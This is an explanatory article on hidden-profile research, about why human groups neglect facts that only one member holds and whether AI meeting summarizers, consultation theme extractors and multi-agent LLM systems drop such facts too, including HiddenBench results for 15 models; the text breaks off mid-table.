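# Do AI Summarizers and Deliberation Assistants Drop Information That Only One Group Member Holds?

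## What hidden-profile experiments measure, and what it would mean for an AI to drop unique facts

People often make decisions in groups because each member knows something the others do not. Since 1985 psychologists have run experiments on how well groups combine that knowledge, and groups mostly do it badly. They talk about what everybody knew beforehand, and a fact that only one person brought tends to have little effect, even when it should change the decision. AI systems now write up meetings, sort replies to government consultations and merge the findings of other AI agents, so they can affect which facts reach the group. They might drop the same facts that human groups do, or they might do better, since a program can reread every word of a transcript.

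In an invented example of the problem, a committee of three has to choose between two buildings for a clinic, Mill Road and Park Street. Seven equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Fact | Doctor | Accountant | Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Street has the lower rent | knows | knows | knows |
| Park Street is beside a bus stop | knows | knows | knows |
| Park Street has its own car park | knows | knows | knows |
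| Mill Road has more rooms | knows | knows | knows |
| Most of the patients live within a walk of Mill Road | knows | | |
| Mill Road's landlord will pay for a lift | | knows | |
| Mill Road could open three months sooner | | | knows |
| **Park Street against Mill Road, as each member sees it** | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

All three members arrive preferring Park Street and would vote for it unanimously. Every fact they hold is true and none of them has reasoned badly, but when all seven facts are put in one list, four support Mill Road and three support Park Street.

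Psychologists call this kind of decision task a hidden profile. Each member's own facts point to a wrong option, and only the pooled facts reveal the best one. A shared fact is relevant information that every member has before discussion, such as the rent. A unique fact is known to only one member, such as the landlord's offer (older papers call it "unshared"). Park Street is the decoy, the wrong option that looks best before members pool their facts, and decoy facts are the true facts in its favour. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) contrasts the hidden profile with a "manifest" one, where shared and unique facts favour the same option. A group can choose well in a manifest profile by voting at once, but in a hidden profile the members first have to tell each other what they know.

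### The 1985 experiment

The design goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which 228 students at Miami University acted as political caucuses. Each student read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president, then met three other students to pick one. A full profile had 16 items, from hobbies and grades to positions on dormitory rules and drinking ordinances. Other students had rated the items in advance as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative items, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was the best candidate only in the sense that the information available to the group favoured him, since nobody could prove the choice right.

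In the full-information condition, all four members of a group read all 16 items on each candidate. In the other two conditions, each student read only ten items on each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else in the group had. Stasser and Titus split the items so that all of A's bad points were shared and all of his good points were unique, two to a member. In one of the two split conditions, every member saw all of B's good points and only one of his four bad ones, so B looked best to most people. In the other, half of each group read descriptions that favoured B and half read descriptions that favoured C. The researchers expected the resulting disagreement to draw out more facts.

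The students privately noted their preferences, handed back the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered and then talked until they agreed. They were warned in the instructions that other members might have information they lacked.

| Condition | Students preferring A before discussion | Students preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
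| Divided, most members leaning to B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Overall, the groups with divided information chose A 18% of the time, although the members of each group together knew all eight of A's good points. Discussion strengthened the students' initial preferences. Where most leaned to B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Splitting the group between B and C did not help A either.

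Across all conditions, 31 groups began with a majority or unanimous preference, and 30 of them chose that candidate. Seven groups with divided information picked A, but each had at least two members who had favoured him from the start, so pooling may not explain even those choices. The memory test also shows little sign of pooling. After discussion, students with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points than before, but most of them had already read those. They did not recall significantly more of his bad points, most of which only one of the four members had read.

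The finding is the gap between 83% and 18%. The 18% alone would mean little, because a group can miss the best candidate for reasons unrelated to who knew what. Even with every fact, a third of the students preferred B or C. Every later hidden-profile test therefore needs the same full-information control. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built it into HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents. They kept a machine-generated task only if agents answering alone were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with one member's portion.

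Li and colleagues also gave three tasks to human groups, and discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people with full information. So the size of the failure varies a good deal with the task. Indifference and conflicting preferences do not seem to explain it. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups chose the inferior option most of the time, even though participants were paid and given common preferences.

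### Unique facts, minority views and lone right answers

A unique fact is different from a minority view, which is an opinion that few contributors hold. If the surveyor prefers Mill Road on the same facts as everyone else, a summary that leaves this out may treat the surveyor unfairly, but the committee loses no evidence. The 1985 experiment illustrates the difference. Roughly a quarter of the students with divided information preferred A at the start. They held a minority view but had read no more about A than the students around them. Every student who preferred B had two good facts about A that nobody else had.

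A correct answer that only a minority gives is different from a fact that only one member holds. If two of five AI agents get a calculation right, all five had the same problem in front of them. A majority vote would discard the right answer, but anyone could recover it by checking the working. Checking the doctor's reasoning would not reveal the landlord's offer to the accountant, because only the accountant knows about it.

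A unique fact can be trivial or favour the decoy, so it isn't necessarily valuable. Uniqueness also depends on what people knew before the discussion, which makes a transcript an unreliable guide to it. If everyone knew the rent but only the accountant mentioned it, that fact would look unique in the transcript.

### The AI systems in the middle

An AI aggregator is a system that turns the input of several people or agents into one summary, statement, set of themes or decision. The most familiar kind is the meeting summarizer, such as the one in Microsoft Teams, which writes notes while people talk, lists the key decisions and open questions, and summarizes the full transcript afterwards.

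Theme extractors work on larger collections of text. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built one, called Consult, to analyse the public's free-text replies to government consultations. According to DSIT's published description, *Consult*, a language model first labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws topics from batches of replies, merges similar topics, rewords them neutrally and assigns each reply to the topics it touches. Civil servants review the output, and the tool makes no decisions. Departments can join a waitlist ahead of a rollout across government in 2027, according to the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). Because a topic is a category, a fact can be lost even when its topic is kept. For example, a shopkeeper's figure for what a new food label would cost could be recorded only as one more reply under "descriptive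 food labelling".

Other aggregators write statements for a group to endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind. Participants write down their opinions on a question such as lowering the voting age. One model drafts many candidate statements of common ground, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system returns the winner of a simulated election. Participants then criticise the statement and the system revises it. In tests, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. These results are reassuring about minority views but leave open what happens to facts, since a statement could balance the two camps exactly and still omit a fact that only one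 participant knew.

The last kind of aggregator makes the decision itself, or at least writes the final answer, from the reports of other AI agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts, sends a subagent to research each part, and combines their distilled findings. The subagents deliberately shorten what they pass on. In one example, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on 50 to 100. Anthropic also warns of a "telephone game" in which each handoff degrades the information. If each subagent has read different sources, most of the facts it reports are unique to it.

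An AI facilitator takes part in a live discussion to guide the process, for instance by drawing out quiet members, but does not hold the facts itself. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) put one into human groups working on a hidden profile. Unlike an aggregator, which has to work with what people have already said, a facilitator can change what they say. Products can combine the two functions (Microsoft's note-taker, called Facilitator, also keeps the agenda and runs a timer), but surveys of the field separate them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which reports on 50 cases from 22 countries collected with the OECD, lists facilitation apart from "sense-making", the analysis and summary of what citizens wrote, which is among the most widespread uses.

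### Three places to lose a fact

Somebody has to state a unique fact, the summary has to keep it, and whoever decides has to give it proper weight. As a formula:

P(a fact counts) = P(stated) × P(kept, if stated) × P(used, if kept)

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, distinguish the same three points of failure in groups of AI agents, and note that the accuracy of the final decision does not show which one occurred. The last factor is a simplification, because a reader can give a fact only part of its due weight. A group that talks face to face and keeps no notes has no summary, so the middle factor depends on what its members remember.

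Here is the formula with invented numbers.

| | Stated | Kept, if stated | Used, if kept | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Unique fact | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

The shared fact is less than twice as likely as the unique one to get through any single stage, but by the end it is three times as likely to count. A summarizer that kept everything would raise the unique fact's chance of counting only from 0.21 to 0.30, because half the time nobody mentions it. In the clinic committee's case, if all four shared facts count, Mill Road comes out ahead only when all three unique facts count too. If each unique fact has an independent 0.21 chance of counting, that happens about one time in a hundred.

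Experiments on people suggest that the third factor matters even when the summary includes the fact. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) gave participants written information that contained every relevant fact. They concluded that almost half of all groups would fail to solve the hidden profile even after a complete exchange, because members judge new facts by the preference they already hold.

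### When an omission is a bias

The retention gap measures the middle stage directly. It is the percentage of shared facts that a summary keeps minus the percentage of unique facts it keeps, counting only facts that somebody stated. If a summary keeps seven of ten shared facts and four of ten unique ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. A gap of zero means the summary kept both kinds at the same rate, and a negative gap means it kept unique facts at a higher rate.

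Imel and colleagues computed the gap for some mechanical rules for choosing which claims to keep, in discussions where scripted agents stated every fact and the notes had room for about 60% of the material. Keeping claims in order of first mention retained 86% of the shared facts and 26% of the unique ones, a gap of 60 points. This gap arose because the first speaker had stated all the shared facts before anyone else spoke. Picking claims at random gave a gap of 3 to 6 points, and keeping the rarest claims first gave one of about −86. They give no figure for summaries that a model wrote in its own words. Their count looked for exact wording, so it would miss paraphrased facts. Measuring a real summarizer therefore requires a human or machine judge to decide whether each fact is still there.

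An accuracy check will not catch this kind of loss. In one of their examples, a supplier of hospital scanners has passed every electrical safety inspection but has taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Notes that keep the first fact and omit the second contain no errors, but they can change who wins the contract.

Every summary drops something. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* makes this point about public consultations, where any compression determines what an institution sees. Suppose the clinic committee's notes have room for four of the seven facts, and a neutral program picks four at random. Of the 35 possible selections, Mill Road leads in 13, the two buildings tie in 18, and Park Street leads in four. Random loss often hides Mill Road's lead but rarely reverses it. A program that prefers shared facts keeps the same four every time, and Park Street wins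 by three to one. The neutral program would also produce those notes once in 35 tries on average, so a single set of notes without the landlord's offer doesn't prove that the program prefers shared facts.

Research on fairness in summarization faces a similar problem. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes one measure for a single summary, Equal Coverage, and another for a whole collection, Coverage Parity, because a system's summaries can each look acceptable while underrepresenting the same group across the collection. According to *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), Equal Coverage takes the estimated probability that a summary covers each source document, subtracts the average over all documents, and then measures how far each social group's documents are from that average. The retention gap is similar,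 but it compares facts by how many people hold them instead of comparing documents by social group. A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other, because a summarizer that drops every unique fact from both sides of a dispute may still cover the two sides equally.

Even a consistent gap across many summaries could be due to content, because shared and unique facts usually differ in content too. In the clinic example, the shared facts are plain ones about things like rent and parking, while one of the unique facts concerns a landlord's promise. A summarizer might drop the promise because it sounds tentative, in which case it would have been just as likely to drop it if all three members had mentioned it. To test this, researchers can keep the sentence word for word and change only who holds it, giving it to all three members in some runs and to one member in the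 others. Imel and colleagues built a benchmark on that principle. A careful test also has to control for timing and repetition, since a fact that more people hold tends to come up earlier and more often.

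## Why human groups neglect facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have found several reasons why groups neglect facts that only one member knows. Some depend on human weaknesses that an AI system may lack, such as a poor memory or a wish to look competent. Others would apply to any procedure that combines the opinions of several people or programs.

### More holders, more chances to mention a fact

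Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has the same probability p of mentioning it, whatever the others do. The group misses the fact only if every holder leaves it out. One holder leaves it out with probability 1 − p, and n holders all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

P(stated) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. When four members know a fact, the chance that all four leave it out is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so it comes up about 76% of the time. This difference arises even though no member prefers shared facts or thinks them more important. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, trace this model to Stasser and Titus, who used it to explain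 their early results.

| Chance that a holder mentions the fact | Unique fact comes up | Fact with four holders comes up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

The disadvantage is largest when people mention little of what they know, so it grows with the amount they have to remember. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* illustrates this with an experiment that reused the 1985 design but replaced the descriptions of candidates with positive, neutral or negative ratings. Each positive rating added $1 to a candidate's value, each negative one subtracted 50 cents, and students earned the value of the candidate their group chose. They had three minutes to study 30 ratings before handing the sheets back, and on average they could recall 33% of them.

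One round copied the 1985 split. The best candidate's eight good points were unique and its four bad ones shared, while the decoy's four good points were shared and its four bad ones unique. Counting every rating, the best candidate was worth $6 and the decoy $2. But if each student recalls 33% of the ratings, the group recalls a shared rating with probability 0.80 and a unique one with probability 0.33. Based on the ratings an average group would recall, the best candidate is worth about $1.05 and the decoy about $2.54. Such a group would pick the decoy even if its members stated everything they remembered and added it up correctly. According to the researchers, students would have had to remember more than 58% of the ratings for the best candidate to come out ahead.

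In the rounds without sheets, 2 of 18 groups found the best candidate. When students could keep their sheets during the discussion, all 12 groups did. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but memory was the main obstacle.

The disadvantage should fade in a long discussion. If members avoid repeating themselves, they use up the shared facts first, so new facts raised later are more likely to be unique. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite several studies by Larson and colleagues that found this pattern. They add that groups often don't get that far, because members stop looking for new information once they agree.

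Members also repeat shared facts proportionally more often than unique ones. The formula does not explain this, because once the accountant has told the clinic committee about the landlord's offer, any of the three members could bring it up again. The other two may remember it less well because they have heard it only once, but how other people react to a shared fact probably matters too.

Sampling hurts unique facts whenever several people or programs each leave out some of what they know. This would apply to AI agents that each post a short message about a long file, but not to a single program that has every member's notes. That program could still leave facts out for other reasons.

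### The common knowledge effect

Widely known facts can dominate a group's decision even if the group treats all facts equally in discussion. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students. Each member first judged the students alone, and then the group agreed on a joint judgment. The more members had read a piece of information beforehand, the more it influenced the joint judgment, a pattern called the common knowledge effect.

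A group can give too little weight to a fact that only one member knows even if its discussion is unbiased. In a hypothetical case, three people estimate a student's exam mark, and each lowers their estimate by 12 points if they have read that the student skipped most lectures. The average falls by 12 points if all three have read this, but by only 4 if one has. In general, a fact that would move one person's judgment by w moves the average of N people by w × n/N, where n is the number of people who know it. So if the three settle on the average of their initial estimates, a fact known to one of them has a third of the influence of a fact known to all, whatever they discuss.

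Gigone and Hastie's groups seem to have worked roughly like this. Gigone and Hastie later concluded that the members had exchanged and combined opinions and ignored almost everything else. Brodbeck and colleagues report that the groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, or about one every minute and a half. That pace leaves little time for evidence, so slower groups may do better. Brodbeck and colleagues also describe a 1983 study of juries in which about a third voted early and frequently, another third reviewed the evidence before choosing a verdict, and the rest had no clear style.

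In a hidden profile, a fact that only one member knows may never be discussed, which is worse than being given less weight. The three members of the clinic committee all arrive preferring Park Street, so if they only compare preferences, they find nothing to discuss.

The common knowledge effect requires that members form judgments before they meet and that a procedure then combine them. No one has to forget or distrust a fact. A program that averaged separate estimates from three AI agents, each given different files, would therefore show the same effect, however good the agents were.

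### How a first preference affects the reading of new facts

People can still make the wrong choice after seeing every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with individuals instead of groups. Participants first read partial information about a personnel decision, and then read the record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged all the facts. Most of the participants whose own information had been misleading still missed the best candidate, even though they had seen every fact and nobody had pressed them to agree.

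The researchers attributed this to preference-consistent evaluation, in which people rate a fact more highly when it supports the option they already prefer. Faulmüller and colleagues point out that people can do this without intending to. A fact that contradicts a person's view suggests that something may be wrong, so the person examines it more closely and finds more faults in it. For example, a committee member who prefers Park Street may ask whether Mill Road's landlord has promised the lift in writing, but never ask whether the car park at Park Street is big enough.

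People's initial preferences also affect what they say. The German study *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2003) found that participants preferred to discuss and request information that fitted their preference. So the same bias can keep a fact out of the discussion, or reduce the weight people give it if somebody does mention it.

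In the discussion records used in the 2003 experiments, whenever someone stated a shared fact, the other members confirmed that they had it too. Most of the confirmed facts favoured the decoy, so participants might have been following the confirmations instead of their own preferences. To separate the two explanations, Faulmüller and colleagues wrote a record in which the confirmed facts favoured candidate B, while some participants had started with information that favoured candidate C. Of those participants, 58% stayed with C, 23% moved to A, the best candidate, and 19% moved to B. Among participants who had started with information favouring B, 58% stayed with B, so people kept their first choice equally often whether or not the confirmations supported it.

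The second experiment replaced the discussion record with three plain lists of facts about candidates for a professorship, which together formed a hidden profile.

| What participants did | Share choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose a candidate, then read the other two lists | 25% of 16 people |
| Read all three lists before choosing | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one combined list without repeated facts | 87% of 15 people |
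| Read one list each, chose a candidate, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |
| Read the combined list, chose a candidate, then discussed in threes | 100% of 5 groups |

The people in the first two rows saw the same lists, which repeated the shared facts. Those in the first row did much worse because they had made a choice after reading only one list. Repetition by itself did little harm, since people who read all three lists at once did almost as well as people who read the combined list. The difference was too small, given the sample sizes, to count as evidence of harm.

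The samples also limit the comparison with real groups. If each of three people has a 25% chance of seeing the answer, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that none of them sees it, which is close to the researchers' estimate of almost half. The real groups failed far more often, presumably because members also left facts out. But there were only 15 real groups, and the gap between their 7% success rate and the individuals' 25% could be due to chance.

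This cause can apply to an AI system only if the system has something like an initial preference. A summarizer that reads every contribution before writing is in the position of the people in the second row. One that drafts a conclusion early and revises it as more reports arrive may be closer to the people in the first row.

### Agreement and reputation

The accountant and the surveyor can confirm the doctor's statement that Park Street has its own car park, but neither the doctor nor the surveyor can confirm what the accountant says about the landlord's offer. Psychologists call such confirmation social validation. In an experiment that Brodbeck and colleagues describe, participants valued items more when other group members could corroborate them, whether the participants had known the items beforehand or heard them from somebody else. Brodbeck and colleagues distinguish this from ownership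 bias, the tendency to trust one's own information more than other people's. This bias also works against a unique fact, because everyone except its holder hears it from someone else.

Confirmation can also benefit the speaker. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman proposed in 1999 that people who state shared facts seem competent because listeners recognize the facts as correct and relevant. Listeners nod or agree, which encourages the speaker to mention more shared facts. Listeners benefit too, because they learn that someone else thinks what they know is worth mentioning. The researchers called this mutual enhancement, and it would explain why groups keep returning to shared facts after everyone has heard the unique ones.

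Influence seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, "cognitively central" members, who had more information in common with the rest of the group, were more influential than peripheral members. A specialist invited for knowledge the others lack may therefore have less influence on the group.

These causes require group members who react to each other, and mutual enhancement also requires speakers who care about those reactions. A program that summarizes a meeting has no standing in the group to protect, but the transcript it reads still contains the reactions. If three people said "yes, I saw that too" about the car park and nobody replied to the accountant, a summarizer could infer from the replies that the car park mattered more than the accountant's point.

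### How large the effects are

Two large reviews have pooled the experiments. *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* (Myers, 2018) cites one of them, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), as evidence that many researchers have replicated the effect. The other, *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. In 23 studies of hidden profiles, the correlation between whether information was shared beforehand and how much groups discussed it was 0.69, where equal attention would have given a figure near zero. The review converts this to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, large by the usual standards of psychology. The bias toward shared information was weaker in tasks with a demonstrably right answer (0.62 in 19 studies) than in matters of judgment (0.86 in four).

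They also found that groups that discussed more unique information performed better, with a correlation of 0.50 across 25 studies. The correlation between performance and general openness, such as keeping each other informed about progress, was 0.32. Both figures include a correction for unreliable measurement, and results varied a lot from study to study. The studies usually measured performance by the quality of a decision in an experiment. Only two of the studies on unique information used an objective outcome, such as profit or a simulation score, and the correlation in those two was 0.24.

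Teams of similar members shared more information than mixed teams did. Mixed teams usually have more unique facts to exchange, so the teams that would gain the most from sharing information seem to share less of it.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that whether more discussion helps a group depends on what the group discusses. They asked groups of three which of two professors had been the nominee for a teaching award. Every member got half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among the three. Groups spent more of the discussion on the shared half, but the amount they said about it had no effect on the quality of their decisions. Only the amount of unique information they discussed and the members' preferences beforehand affected quality. The design partly guaranteed this, because the researchers had distributed the information so that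 the right choice wasn't obvious before discussion. Still, a long and thorough discussion can be useless if it covers what everyone has already read.

### Whether members withhold facts on purpose

Most of these explanations assume that members want the group to succeed. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero questioned that assumption in 2004, arguing that people decide what to share according to their own goals. Someone may keep quiet about a fact because it weakens the option they favour, or because mentioning it would make them look inconsistent. If so, groups neglect unique facts partly because members withhold them on purpose, which better memory would not prevent.

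Withholding can't fully explain the neglect, though it probably happens in real committees. The students who earned money from their group's choice all gained from the same outcome, so they had no reason to hide anything. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a second experiment, in which groups filled in a checklist of ratings as they talked. They completed 60% of the checklists, and the rest were missing at most 29% of their entries. Most of the groups still chose the wrong candidate.

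Opposed interests may not worsen this neglect either. In an experiment by Myers, 117 students in groups of three chose between two options. All members gained if their group chose the correct option, but each also had a stake in one of the options, whether or not it was correct. In some groups every member received a clue about the correct option, and in others only one did. Myers did not find, in this experiment or a second one, that the clue had less influence when only one member held it. Myers suggests that conflict may make groups rely less on what they already know.

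That result is encouraging for political deliberation, where interests usually do conflict, but it is weak evidence that the effect disappears. The first experiment had only 39 groups across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. There were also only two informative clues, which a small group can easily discuss in full. The clinic committee has four shared facts to discuss as well as the unique ones, and most real decisions involve far more facts.

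### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The same checklists also suggest that groups failed partly because individual members misremembered the ratings. Students in the second experiment saw only 12 ratings each. They recalled 85% of them correctly, got 13% wrong and left the rest blank. If they had forgotten the other 15% rather than getting any wrong, the researchers' model predicts that 78% of the groups would have found the best candidate. Only 14 of the 40 groups (35%) did.

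In 93% of cases, the groups chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on their own checklist, but many of the checklists were wrong. Other members could object when a student misremembered a shared rating, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes. But if the rating was unique, no other member knew the correct one. Of the 26 groups that failed to choose the best candidate, 21 had a wrong unique rating, and correcting it might have led them to that candidate. The researchers calculated that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected unique ratings as often as shared ones.

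On this account, the failure is mostly a property of hidden profiles. The account also gives an innocent reason for spending more time on shared facts, since two people who remember the same fact differently have a disagreement to settle. The researchers acknowledge that bare ratings may be unusually easy to mix up. They reply that students in the 1985 experiment, who read real descriptions, probably made even more errors of judgment, but that comparison rests on an assumption they call extreme.

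Mistaken memories can't explain the results of Faulmüller and colleagues, though. Their participants had every list in writing, and three quarters of those who had already chosen a candidate still got it wrong. So there are at least two problems, and a written record solves only one of them. An AI agent that can reread its files should rarely confuse a good rating with a bad one. But a program that summarizes a human meeting will repeat whatever the accountant misremembered about the landlord's offer, because nothing else in the transcript contradicts it.

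### When more reports deserve more weight

Because people can make mistakes, it is reasonable to trust a fact more when several people report it independently. A group that gives less weight to facts that only one member knows is therefore not necessarily irrational, but it is hard to judge how much less weight those facts deserve.

The error rate from the checklist experiment gives a rough estimate of how much weight a group should give a fact that only one member reports. When students wrote down a rating, it was right about 87% of the time. Suppose that a rating is either good or bad, and that both are equally likely before anyone speaks. If one person reports that it is good, the chance that it is good is 87%. If three people independently report the same thing, the odds that it is good are (0.87/0.13)³, or about 300 to 1. Counting a good point as +1 and a bad point as −1, the single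 report is worth 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, and the triple report is worth 0.99. The group should therefore give the unique fact about three quarters of the weight of the shared one, but a group of three that averages its members' earlier judgments gives it only one third.

So some discount is justified, but one as large as averaging produces is hard to defend unless people are much less reliable than these students were. The calculation also assumes that the three reports are independent. If all three members of the clinic committee read about the car park in the same brochure, their agreement makes a slip of memory unlikely but doesn't show that the brochure was right. In that case, a fact all three know is no better supported than the landlord's offer would be if the accountant had it in writing.

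### How realistic the tasks are

Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the right choice depends on the unique facts. In ordinary decisions, shared and unique facts may well favor the same option, in which case a simple vote would be enough. Brodbeck and colleagues note that shared facts also help members understand each other, so some attention to them is useful.

In the clinic example, the problem would be rare if chance decided who knew what. Four of the seven facts favour Mill Road and three favour Park Street. There are 35 ways to pick which four facts everyone knows, with the other three going to one member each. The members arrive preferring Park Street in only four of them. In the other 31, a majority already prefers Mill Road, so a vote without discussion would give the right answer.

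But facts usually aren't distributed at random among a group's members. An estate agent who wants to let Park Street will tell everybody about the rent and the car park. Somebody has to telephone Mill Road's landlord to find out about the lift, and only the caller will know the answer. Facts that are easy to find, or that someone wants to advertise, tend to become shared, and they may consistently favour one option. Nobody seems to have counted how often this produces a true hidden profile, so the low success rates in experiments do not show how often real committees go wrong.

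There is some evidence that unique facts also matter in tasks without a hidden profile. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that information sharing correlated with better performance in these tasks (0.36 and 0.37), but each figure comes from only four studies, and good teams might simply share more. The failure to solve hidden profiles extends beyond students. Brodbeck and colleagues put the usual success rate between 0% and 30%, in experiments that included junior and senior practitioners and covered medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and hiring.

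Participants also usually have to give their papers back before the discussion, which is unrealistic because managers can take their files into a meeting. The students who kept their sheets got a perfect score, but that may not carry over to real meetings because their task was easy. Each rating had a fixed value in dollars, so they only had to read the ratings out and add them up. A real committee has to decide how much a lift is worth compared with a car park, so a member's first preference can affect the result much more.

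## AI agents that each hold a different fact

An AI agent can reread its files throughout a discussion, so it should not forget a fact the way students do after handing back their sheets, but it can still fail to mention it. When Li and colleagues ran HiddenBench, their set of 65 hidden profiles for AI agents, most agents still chose the wrong option after discussion. The main reason seems to be that some of the unique facts never came up.

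### How the tasks work

The researchers wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from published experiments on people. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. The researchers told it to write shared facts that point to a decoy, plus one unique fact per agent. The decoy had to look best to anyone who knew the shared facts and a single unique one, and removing any one unique fact had to leave the answer uncertain. GPT-4.1 produced 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers tried each on GPT-4.1 agents in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with divided facts. They kept the tasks that agents usually solved with all the facts but rarely with one member's portion.

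In one of the handwritten tasks, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate before heavy rain returns. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent knows one more fact that the others don't.

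| Agent | Unique fact | What follows when agents combine the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | With agent 1's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | With agent 4's fact: the tunnel is blocked |
| 4 | A huge fire has blocked the supply truck | With agent 3's fact: the tunnel is blocked |

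Only the driveway to North Hill is still usable, so North Hill is the right answer. It is harder to recognize that a fact matters in this task than in the 1985 one. A student who had read something good about candidate A could see that it was good, but agent 3 has no particular reason to think that the truck's route matters until agent 4 mentions the fire.

Unlike the 1985 students, the HiddenBench agents get no warning that other members may have different information. Their instructions limit each message to one or two sentences. Every agent votes before and after the discussion, and accuracy is the share of agents that vote for the right option.

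### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. Before discussion, agents that each had only some of the facts chose correctly between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. After discussion, they were correct 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, had the largest gap between the two conditions, at 75 points. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Bigger models did not reliably do better in groups, and neither did models that were better at solving the tasks alone.

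An accuracy of 30% can occur even when agents state most of their unique facts, because the tasks require every one. Most of the tasks have four agents, so each agent needs to hear three facts from the others. Suppose that each unique fact comes up with probability p, and that an agent who hears all three is right as often as a single agent with full information (80.7%). On these assumptions, accuracy would be 0.807 × p³, which equals 30.1% when the agents state about 72% of their unique facts. Correct guesses by agents who missed a fact would make the true percentage stated somewhat lower.

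The comparison with people uses three tasks. Li and colleagues recruited 96 people, who chatted online in 24 groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned $1 for a correct answer and another $1 if the whole group was right.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

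Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. People therefore pooled their facts better, although GPT-4.1 made better use of a complete set. The format may explain part of the difference, since a free chat leaves more room for detail than messages of one or two sentences.

### Longer discussions and larger groups

Li and colleagues then tested whether changing the discussion would help, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. They suggest that a long discussion reinforces a wrong consensus, but the drop from 15 rounds to 20 is only slightly larger than the combined margins of error, so it may be chance. Extra rounds didn't bring GPT-4.1 anywhere near the 73.3% it reaches with all the facts. In human groups, unique facts tend to surface late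 in the discussion, but there is little sign of that here.

Larger groups did worse. The researchers generated new tasks for groups of five, six and seven. The last column below is a rough prediction. It assumes that agents state each unique fact 72% of the time, whatever the group size, and that an agent answers correctly only if the others state all their facts.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | Gain | Predicted after discussion |
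|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34.8 points | 52% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 25.0 points | 37% |
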